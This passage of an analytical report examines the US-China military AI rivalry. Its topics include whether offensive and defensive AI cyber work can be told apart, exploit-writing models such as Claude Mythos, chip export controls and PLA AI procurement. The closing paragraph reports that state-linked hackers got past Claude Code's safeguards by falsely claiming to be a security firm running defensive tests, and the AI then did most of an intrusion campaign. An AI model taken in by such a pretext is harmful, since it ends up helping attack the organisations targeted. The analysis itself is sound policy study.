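All three readings can be partly right. Lobbying may start a race that fear then sustains, and a state may be a security seeker on AI but expansionist on Taiwan. Some of the most quoted evidence, such as rising budgets, alarmed speeches and claims to be acting in defence, would appear whether the rivalry is a spiral, a contest with an aggressor or a race driven by contractors. The readings differ more in what they predict about timing, the kind of weapons each side buys and, above all, what happens after one side holds back.

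| What to look at | If it is a spiral | If one side is a real threat | If the race is made at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of new programmes | Each side's increases follow the other's | The expansionist builds when it sees an opening, whatever its rival does | Increases follow budget rounds, elections and new products |
| Response to costly, visible restraint | The rival eases off, perhaps slowly | The rival presses on or asks for more | Little change, and supporters find a new reason to continue |
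| Choice of weapons | Protective tools where they would do the job | Tools for surprise and for taking territory, even where protective ones would do | Whatever domestic suppliers and services want to sell or run |
| Estimates of the rival | Too high on both sides, and lower after better information | Roughly right about the expansionist, or too low | Too high in ways that suit the people making them, and slow to change |
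| Who talks most about a race | Officials and officers who cite the other side's actions | Leaders who say what they would do with a lead | People seeking contracts, funding or lighter regulation |
| Effect of a hotline or better information | Fewer alarms and less pressure to arm | Little, and the expansionist may exploit it | Little, unless it also weakens the case for spending |

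## Can offensive AI work be told apart from defensive work?

Washington and Beijing can judge each other by the weapons they buy only if outsiders can tell defensive tools from tools for surprise attack, a property called distinguishability. Naval attachés could count the guns on a battleship, but most offensive AI work is software, and the same software can often be used for both attack and defence.

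### Searching for flaws

Attackers and defenders search for software flaws in the same way. Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let a stranger crash the program or take it over. To find one, either side reads the code, guesses where it might fail, feeds the program an input meant to trigger the failure and watches what happens. A crash proves that the flaw is real. After that, a defender corrects the code and sends out a *patch*, while an attacker keeps the flaw secret and builds an *exploit*, an input that uses the flaw to take control of the machine.

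The US government ran the largest public test of AI for finding and repairing software flaws as a defensive project. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that would do this without human help. The software was open-source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code, and hospitals and utilities depend on much of it. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs and modelled most of them on past mistakes. Seven finalists, from 42 teams, then left their systems running for about 143 hours. Each had $85,000 worth of cloud computing and $50,000 in credit for language models.

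An entrant could earn up to two points for proving a flaw with an input that made the program misbehave, and up to six for a patch. Both lost value with time, so a last-minute patch earned half as much as an immediate one. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, teams had built patches as well as exploits to use against their opponents.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

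These results are good evidence that machines can repair software cheaply. They are weaker evidence of how clever the machines were, because Zhang and colleagues later ran a standard *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software many altered inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. The contest also shows how similar defensive and offensive systems are. If the organisers had given six points for an exploit and two for a patch, the teams could have kept much of the same code for finding flaws. Observers know that the project was defensive because DARPA published the scoring rules and released the winning systems for anyone to inspect.

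### Mythos

In early 2026, the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it still looked like a usable way to tell defensive AI work from offensive work. Claude Opus 4.6, then the best public model from the American company Anthropic, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them, so an observer could fairly have called it a defensive tool.

The line held for about a month, until Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced one 181 times. Mythos also found unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its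 security. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than 20,000 dollars. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning.

Nobody trained Mythos specifically to exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, that skill came from general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently, and the same gains made the model better at patching. This makes offensive AI work harder to tell apart from defensive work, because a government that builds a better programming assistant for its tax office also gets a better hacking tool, even if it did not intend to.

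The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes 32 linked steps, from first look to full takeover, that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test shows what the model can do to small, poorly protected networks but is weaker evidence of what it can do to well-guarded ones.

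Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use it to secure their own software and widely shared code. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software received access. In June Anthropic added 150 more, in fields such as power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were using Mythos.

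The main reason Anthropic gave was that other companies would soon have similar models, and it wanted the most important software repaired first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at combining flaws into complete attacks worried them most. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave a second reason, that such abilities were one more argument for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese official could accept the first reason entirely, but the second repeats the dominance argument in a document about protecting hospitals and banks.

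The partner list for Anthropic's Mythos model looked defensive. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), organisations with access were mainly scanning their own systems, but in April it was unclear how the model was being used by the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a later Financial Times report that the agency uses Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site to adapt it. The reported rationale, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, is that America's adversaries will surely do the same.

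The government was also using Mythos to test its own networks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, cites an American official who said that the model had found weaknesses in classified systems during a red-team exercise. If the Financial Times is right, the same model also helped the government break into other people's networks. An analyst in Beijing who knew every technical detail of Mythos would still not know whether the NSA used it more for testing or for breaking in.

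### Counter-AI

Engineers test their own AI by attacking it, and they can use the attacks to repair it. In *adversarial training*, they train the software on patterns that mislead it, paired with the correct labels.

Three researchers connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, take this reasoning much further. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that governments used to judge what a rival might invent by what their own scientists could do. AI may find approaches that no scientist would think of, and it may make unlikely ideas affordable to test. In their example, six mathematicians might cost a million dollars for one promising idea about breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. They conclude that the only way to know what 100,000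 agents on a supercomputer would discover is to run the experiment, so the United States must explore, at scale, the threats that AI could create.

The argument's account of what a country doesn't know is hard to fault, but it gives no point at which the research should stop. A team testing one drone can stop when the drone holds up, but a country can never show that it has imagined every threat. To outsiders, a laboratory looking for ways to defeat missile defences would look the same whether its government meant to fix its own or get past another country's. Generous and colleagues also suggest preparing many different means of attack, so that an enemy's breakthrough could never prevent retaliation, and they acknowledge that this might invite a destabilising arms race.

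The best clue to whether a counter-AI programme is offensive or defensive is whose system it practises on. An army testing its own drones needs only those drones, but one preparing to fool another army's drones needs captured ones or a stand-in model trained to make the same mistakes. The clue fails for camouflage, because hiding a truck from enemy software requires studying how that software detects trucks, even though the purpose is wholly defensive.

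Foreign observers would rarely see enough of this research to judge whether it is offensive or defensive. A satellite can photograph decoy guns at Zhurihe, but a counter-AI researcher may need only a rented computer and a folder of altered pictures, which a satellite can't see. Universities publish a good deal of this work. Their papers show what a country's researchers can do, but reveal little about which methods its armed forces have adopted.

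Sabotage of a rival's AI programme is easy to classify as offensive but hard to detect. A hidden fault in chips bound for a foreign data centre does not strengthen anyone's own systems, so whoever found it would have no doubt that someone meant harm. Any argument would be over whether the harm was justified. Tools made for sabotage may also look ordinary until someone uses them, because a program that corrupts a rival's training data could equally be used to test one's own systems.

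### Autonomous weapons

Observers have more evidence to judge by when AI controls a physical weapon, such as a drone or gun, than when it is only software. The Phalanx, a gun that American warships have carried since 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Its range is only a few kilometres, and it could not be used to invade a country. A Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, but exempts human-supervised ones that protect bases or crewed vehicles from attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. The exemption depends on where the weapon is and what it shoots at, not on how sophisticated its software is.

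Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, is nearer the offensive end. It searches for radar signals and dives into their source, which can help open a path for bombers. But a country under attack could also launch one at the radar guiding an invader's missiles. And the Phalanx protects ships that may be on their way to an attack.

Software makes the physical signs of a weapon's purpose less reliable, because an update can change that purpose overnight. Suppose a country stations 5,000 drones along its coast with instructions to hit landing craft inside its own waters. If the drones can fly 1,000 kilometres, new instructions could send them to attack a neighbour's airfields, and satellite photographs would not show the change. If they can fly only 50 kilometres, the neighbour has less to fear, whatever their instructions. Range, fuel and basing are therefore still better evidence of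 whether a weapon is defensive than any statement about how much autonomy it has.

Even this test gives no clear answer for Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, then commander of US forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Short-range drones that can only sink an invasion fleet are about as close to a purely defensive weapon as AI is likely to offer. But Chinese planners see them as foreign weapons helping to detach part of China.

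### Which side does AI favour?

When attack and defence look alike, the severity of the security dilemma depends on which has the advantage. Corsi and colleagues consider AI itself neutral and think the outcome depends on who can use a system, how its makers release it and what safeguards surround it. They still expect attack often to be easier, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They also note that AI can favour the attacker in one field and the defender in another.

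In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, used simple models of ground invasions and software attacks to study how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In both models, more investment helped the attacker at first and the defender later. When two small armies grow, the invader benefits because it can concentrate on a gap in a border that the defender cannot fully guard. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides does not open new gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling* and thought it might apply where AI mainly does more of something that people already do.

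The pattern is clear in a simplified software example, where a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender search independently, each with probability *p* of finding any particular flaw. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has not patched. If every flaw the defender finds is patched in time, the attacker can use each flaw with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰. If only a share *q* of the flaws the defender finds are patched in time, the probability for each flaw becomes *p*(1 − *qp*).

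| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker succeeds if every patch is in time | Attacker succeeds if nine patches in ten are in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 94 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 61 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9 per cent | 68 per cent |

When tools for finding flaws are weak, attackers rarely find anything. With middling tools, attackers nearly always get in, because each side finds many flaws that the other misses. With excellent tools, attackers rarely get in, because the defender has also found almost every flaw. But that defensive gain mostly disappears if one patch in ten comes too late, and the speed of repair then matters far more than skill at searching.

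The case that AI will favour defence is strong, and stronger than this model makes it look. The two searches are not really independent, because if both sides use similar AI systems, they will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who searches first and patches promptly therefore leaves the attacker little to discover. Software companies can also search their own code before they sell it, which no attacker can do. A patch blocks an exploit on every machine that receives it, whereas the attacker has to break into each one.

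Carlini and colleagues recall that people worried about fuzzers when these tools first became common, and that attackers did use them. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defence, and Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually become one too. They acknowledge that attackers could have the advantage in the meantime if AI companies release models carelessly.

Some defenders are already using AI to find flaws in their own software. In May, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Companies using a public Anthropic model on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla has argued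 that AI could eventually end the era of *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers do not know about. That would also be good for strategic stability, since a government that trusted its networks would have less reason to break into other countries'.

The situation was worse for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic expected the number of patched flaws to rise, since the usual 90-day period for repairs was still running and some patches appear without any announcement. Even so, it concluded that checking and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them, which corresponds to a rising *p* and a lagging *q* in the worked example.

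In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and thought there was "something fishy" about how few of the flaws had been patched. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them, and judges Mythos a major advance at exploiting them. If both are right, defenders should be more worried, because many people can already find flaws, and attackers need the newer skill of exploiting them.

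Patching can also help attackers. A patch shows which lines of code were wrong, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions and work backwards to an exploit. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but Mythos did it alone, starting from a flaw's public reference number and the corrected code. Users who delay an update are therefore in more danger after the patch appears than before.

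The PHP crisis of October 2026 tested these arguments on a large scale. Researchers using AI found two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The flaws let strangers take control of a server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found them before attackers did. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security firms saw attempts to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches. Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

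*PHP2Shell*, a commentator's account (Popular AI, 2026), describes how AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs. Many operators, including government agencies, took their sites offline as a precaution, so the outages do not show that attackers had broken in. The operators of an air-defence network cannot simply take it offline in a crisis.

For ordinary software, defenders will plausibly have the advantage in the long run, but the next few years look difficult. According to a joint report by three security organisations, quoted in CyberScoop, organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Military systems may stay exposed for longer because they change slowly. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, and that the United States plans to keep a submarine class now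 under construction in service until late in this century. An army that updates its equipment every few years could find every flaw in it and still be exposed until the next update.

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider identified a separate danger in *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019). She argued that digital technology makes armed forces more effective but also dependent on it, which gives an enemy something to disable. A rival facing a force that sees and shoots better through its networks has a reason to attack the networks first, and the dependent force has a reason to strike before it loses them. Each side also knows that the other is tempted to strike first, which adds to the pressure.

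AI probably strengthens the incentive to strike first. An army that lets software find targets and direct drone swarms needs data links, computing power and models that nobody has tampered with, and PLA writers already describe attacks on all of these. Schneider's argument could hold even if defence usually wins, since a general may fear a small chance of losing everything at the outset more than a high chance of losing a little. But armies can partly choose how much they depend on AI, and an enemy gains less from striking first against a force that keeps manual backups and practises fighting without its software. Cyberattacks are also unreliable, which gives planners a reason to wait.

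### What an outsider can still see

An observer that cannot infer a state's intentions from a capability has to look at what the state does with it. The useful signs are those that a state planning an attack would find hard to imitate.

*Access rules* are the easiest to see. Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models, with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work for those who qualify. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a similar vetting system at OpenAI. Such rules are good evidence that a company wants to keep criminals out, even by using safeguards that have sometimes blocked legitimate work. They are much weaker evidence of a state's intentions, because an expansionist state would also restrict a powerful hacking tool, to keep it for itself. Anthropic named no Chinese organisation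 among its partners in April, and a list of companies from one country and its allies can look like an arsenal to everyone else.

Chinese users benefit from part of the programme. When Mythos finds a flaw in Linux and a maintainer fixes it, the repair protects servers in China as well as the United States. The programme does not help fix software that only Chinese organisations use.

How a state handles the flaws it finds is better evidence, because reporting a flaw to maintainers gives up a possible way into other countries' networks. But outsiders can't count the flaws it keeps. In April more than 99 per cent of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic, an American company, knew of thousands of openings in software used around the world. Nothing public suggests that it passed any to the NSA, but the agency had the model and could look for flaws itself.

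Anthropic gave outsiders a way to check some of its claims. For some unpatched flaws, it published a *hash*, a short code computed from the full description, and promised to release the description later. Anyone can then confirm that the two match, which proves that Anthropic knew of the flaw when it published the hash, but not that nobody else was told. Outsiders can also check records of repairs. About five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck could not reconcile Anthropic's public ledger with its claim of 421 repaired findings. VulnCheck suspected careless record-keeping, and still considered such AI tools very valuable.

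As models improve, a rival could also test a state's honesty by checking whether it reports the flaws its own models should have found. Suppose Beijing's model easily finds a serious flaw in a common program, and Washington, with a better model, has been scanning that program for a year without reporting it. Either the Americans missed the flaw or they kept it secret. One such case would prove nothing, but 20 would be hard to explain as oversights.

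The choice of *target* is even stronger evidence of intent, though outsiders seldom see it. Searching one's own code is defensive, but searching a foreign radar's software might be preparation for an attack or an attempt to learn whether the radar can detect one's own aircraft. Intent is clearer when the target holds no secrets worth stealing. An intruder in a defence ministry's network may only be spying, but a town's water system holds little useful intelligence, so an intrusion there suggests preparation for sabotage.

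Deployment is the sign of a system's purpose that is hardest to fake and slowest to appear. Drones have to be within range of their targets, and observers can photograph where they are. Attack software has to be inside the network it is meant to disable, so the attacker has to leave evidence there before using it. But the victim may not find that evidence until years later, or until the software disables the network.

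## Does each side's offensive work answer the other's?

If the rivalry is a spiral, each side's new programmes should follow the other's, and the officials who start them should have the other side in mind. The order of events is weak evidence on its own. Large programmes take years to plan, so one that starts a month after a rival's announcement probably has another cause. A government can also cite a rival's move to justify something it already wanted. For each pair of moves, it helps to know whether officials cited the earlier one, whether they could have planned the later one without it, and what was happening in their own country.

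| Earlier move | Later move | Did officials cite the earlier move? | Could they have planned it anyway? | Explanation at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese missile, cyber and anti-satellite forces | US Third Offset, from 2014 | Yes | Partly | The Pentagon wanted its technological edge back |
| Third Offset and US AI plans, 2014–16 | China's AI plan, July 2017 | Indirectly | Partly: an earlier AI plan dates from May 2016 | Growth, ageing, social control |
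| China's military-civil fusion | US chip controls, October 2022 | Yes | Partly: officials also wanted the largest possible lead | Weak: US chip firms stood to lose sales |
| US chip controls | China's drive to make its own chips | Yes | Yes: Beijing named the gap in 2017 | Industrial policy |
| Mythos, April 2026 | PLA request for an AI model for cyber training, July 2026 | No sign of it | Yes: similar requests date from 2024 | Good commercial models are easy to get |
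| Hacking incident linked to China | US pressure on Anthropic to disable two models, July 2026 | Yes | No | Debate over safety rules for AI firms |
| Chinese firms renting US chips abroad | US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Yes | Yes: a House bill dates from 2025 | Nvidia scandal, pressure from Congress |

### The Third Offset and China's AI plan

Most accounts of the military AI rivalry open with the American *Third Offset*, which was itself a response. The Pentagon began developing the strategy in 2014, relying on unmanned systems and automation to make up for advantages that rivals had eroded. By then China had built weapons that could threaten American satellites, networks and ships near its coast. According to The Strategy Bridge's *杀手锏 and 跨越发展*, an article on Chinese "trump cards" and leapfrogging, these weapons had already limited what American forces could do in China's "near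 seas", and the PLA then grew concerned about what would happen if the Third Offset succeeded. American and Chinese historians could therefore each start the sequence with the other country's move and still be accurate.

China's State Council had foreign rivals in mind when it published its AI plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council wrote that "the world's major developed countries" were treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security. It did not name the United States. CNAS's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study from a Washington think tank, dates the Obama administration's AI research plan to October 2016, nine months earlier. According to the Hoover Institution, Beijing's fears of falling behind were raised by that first step towards an American strategy and by the victories of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program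 that mastered the board game Go in spring 2016.

But Beijing had started before Washington published anything. The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a Chinese document from May 2016 translated by CSET, set out to support start-ups and find new sources of growth. Most of the 2017 plan has similar aims. The State Council wanted AI's core industry to be worth more than a trillion yuan a year by 2030, and wanted AI to help with an ageing population and a damaged environment. It also wanted early warning of "group cognition and psychological changes", which would help the Party keep order whatever the United States did.

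China would probably have wanted most of this even without foreign rivals. The rivalry better explains the plan's urgency and its passages on defence, where the council called for technology to move both ways between civilian firms and the armed forces. Fear of falling behind was not the only motive, since the council said in the opening paragraph that it wanted to build a "first-mover advantage".

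### Chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The clearest case of one government answering another's stated policy is the American chip controls of October 2022. The announcement by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), describes them as limits on China's access to high-end chips "used in military applications". In the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS officials wrote that China had put vast resources into modernising its armed forces, partly through military-civil fusion. China's State Council had endorsed this policy of sharing technology between companies and the military in 2017.

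Officials also gave a broader reason. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that BIS, at a public briefing six days later, described its new approach as an effort to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The phrase came from a September speech by Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser. If China convincingly separated its companies from its army, the US could loosen controls aimed at the PLA but not those meant to preserve a lead.

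US export controls probably did not cause China's drive to make its own chips, though Chinese officials often describe it as a response to them. The State Council had already listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses in 2017. The controls probably made the work more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy American chips.

Washington has since relaxed the controls a little. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced Chinese buyers could get with a licence. He also said that few had ordered it, because China was trying to build its own supply. The small number of orders fits both views of China. A hawk could take it as evidence that concessions do not change Beijing's plans, but a security seeker that had lost access to American chips once would also be reluctant to depend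 on them again.

On 16 November 2026 the US government tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. According to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026), data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to sell large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The government also requires licences for chip shipments to firms in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

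The rivalry explains the rule's content, but events in Washington do much to explain its timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, links the resignation to scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to cover remote access, introduced by a New York congressman in 2025, and senators wanted something tougher.

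BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had disagreed over chip restrictions after the scandal, though Bessent played this down. Disputes between departments do not mean that the worry about China was false, but they suggest that a different scandal could have produced a different rule.

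China responded within a day. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the US of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese industry and said China would take "necessary steps". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the US persisted. Two days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen as planned, and they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

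The ministries complained about trade, industry and supply chains. Neither said that the rule would lead China to build more AI for attack. A spiral would require chip controls to push the PLA towards more offensive work, and these statements are not evidence that they do.

### The reactions to Mythos

Mythos ought to be a good test because it was sudden. Before April 2026, few people expected a model that could write working exploits in such numbers, so a government reacting to it would have had to change its plans.

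American agencies soon began using the model themselves, but by July they were also worried about who else might be using its successors. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the administration pressed Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. This is the only entry in the table that officials could hardly have planned beforehand. It is an unusual reaction for an arms race, because the government was asking an American company to withdraw an American capability, including from people who used it for defence.

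The nearest Chinese equivalent to Mythos came from Zhipu, a Beijing AI company under American trade restrictions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes Zhipu's newest model in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In September, an American AI company reported that the model could build complete exploits by itself at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model is *open-weight*, so anyone can download it and run it privately. The House chairmen estimated that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

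Five months seems too short for Zhipu to have started the project in answer to Mythos. Zhipu had been releasing models for years, and if it made them better at coding and reasoning in general, they would have become better at hacking too, as Anthropic's did. A government that wanted a secret weapon would also be unlikely to let a company release it publicly, since American defenders can download it. Criminals can download it too, and the chairmen point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model, but the tool's origin does not show who the attacker was.

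### What the PLA asks to buy

The PLA's requests for proposals are better evidence than its journals, because buying things costs money. In CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 public requests from January 2023 to December 2024 in which the PLA invited companies to bid for AI-related work. They selected these from a larger collection using keywords and a language model, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, sensing, communications, cyber and targeting, and left most of the requests on robots, chips and satellites for later papers.

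They found that the PLA focused particularly on countering what it sees as American strengths, especially at sea, under the sea and in space. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Many notices therefore asked for software to identify submarines by sound, or for models of the ocean noise, salt levels and water temperatures that affect sonar. Others sought more accurate homing torpedoes, systems that track ships by combining readings from many sensors, and algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits. One asked for tools to detect and jam satellite communications.

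The notices show much more clearly than the 2017 plan that the PLA has the United States in mind when it buys AI. Like the journal articles CSET studied earlier, they don't show whether fear or ambition motivates the purchases.

Probasco and colleagues did not count the notices by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks at once, so "many" is an impression from careful reading. Most of the contracts were small, with deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. This looks like experimentation, and the team could not tell which experiments worked. The notices also cover only two years, with no earlier period to compare, so nobody can tell from them whether purchases rose after a particular American announcement.

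Many of the requests had little to do with the United States. The PLA wanted facial recognition for its bases, software to search phones for signs of gambling, and portable equipment for making deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) in Tibet. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA values AI that helps commanders make decisions partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. The PLA would still have these reasons if China and the United States fully reconciled.

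The notices on cyber operations mix attack and defence, as the technology does. One was for an "active cyber defense" platform that would lure intruders into decoy systems, trace them to their source and support countermeasures. Another was for AI to test encryption methods, probably including one that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Such a tool could check the security of Chinese encryption, but breaking a method that Japan has retired would mainly help someone read old intercepted messages.

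The paper recommends that the United States invest in deception and in protection against Chinese sensors, buy technology faster and keep its chip controls, while also talking to China about AI in military decisions. This is sensible advice for an American planner. A PLA analyst who read a similar set of Pentagon contracts would probably give Beijing much the same advice, so a spiral could continue even if everyone on both sides acted sensibly.

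### Commercial models on a cyber range

The House committees reported on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met, that the PLA was asking for commercial Chinese models by name. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the purchasing records, including a 10 July notice that specified DeepSeek for a military cyber range, a closed set of computers on which troops practise. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

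The July notice came three months after Mythos, but the PLA's interest in commercial models predates Mythos. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's models for an office network, and in January 2026 it sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. A request in May named four families of Chinese models that had to work on a network with no internet connection. Mythos may have prompted the step from office work to attack training, but the PLA may equally have already planned it.

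A cyber range with an AI attacker also trains defenders, much as an American red team does. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau to handle cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

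On this evidence, the PLA was doing roughly what Hegseth had ordered the American armed forces to do in January: putting the country's best commercial models to military use. The similarity is awkward for how both governments describe themselves. It is more consistent with a pursuit of parity than with aggression, but it also means that each country is coming to see the other's leading AI companies as part of its military effort.

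The chairmen, both Republicans, were concerned with more than the PLA. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, much of their attention went to American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which had adopted Chinese models. One of their main recommendations was to build an American alternative, which is industrial policy as much as defence. The Department of Homeland Security had already banned DeepSeek from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies in October, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The chairmen added that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

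### Chinese intrusions, and Beijing's denials

The most troubling evidence about Chinese intentions has little to do with AI. American agencies said in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been inside some communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. These networks offer little to spy on, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. Probasco and colleagues treat Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, a separate campaign against telephone companies, as signs that China already has advanced cyber abilities. Security officials from US states told a House hearing in July 2026 that local governments had become central to the defence against such intrusions (IANS, *US lawmakers warn China expanding espionage, cyber operations targeting American states*, 2026).

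Beijing denies all this. China's national computer virus centre argued in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang which American agencies had misrepresented as a state operation. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took this as a tacit admission and a warning.

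If that account is right, the intrusions are meant to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, which Beijing would call deterrence and Washington would call preparation for conquest. The dates give little indication of whether the intrusions were a response to American doctrine. Access going back five years from February 2024 would have begun in early 2019, a few months after the Pentagon adopted defend forward, but the group may well have started planning before that doctrine existed.

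In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations that September and had broken into a few. It was confident that the hackers were working for the Chinese state, and it estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. To get past the model's safeguards, the hackers had falsely told it that it was carrying out defensive tests for a legitimate security firm.

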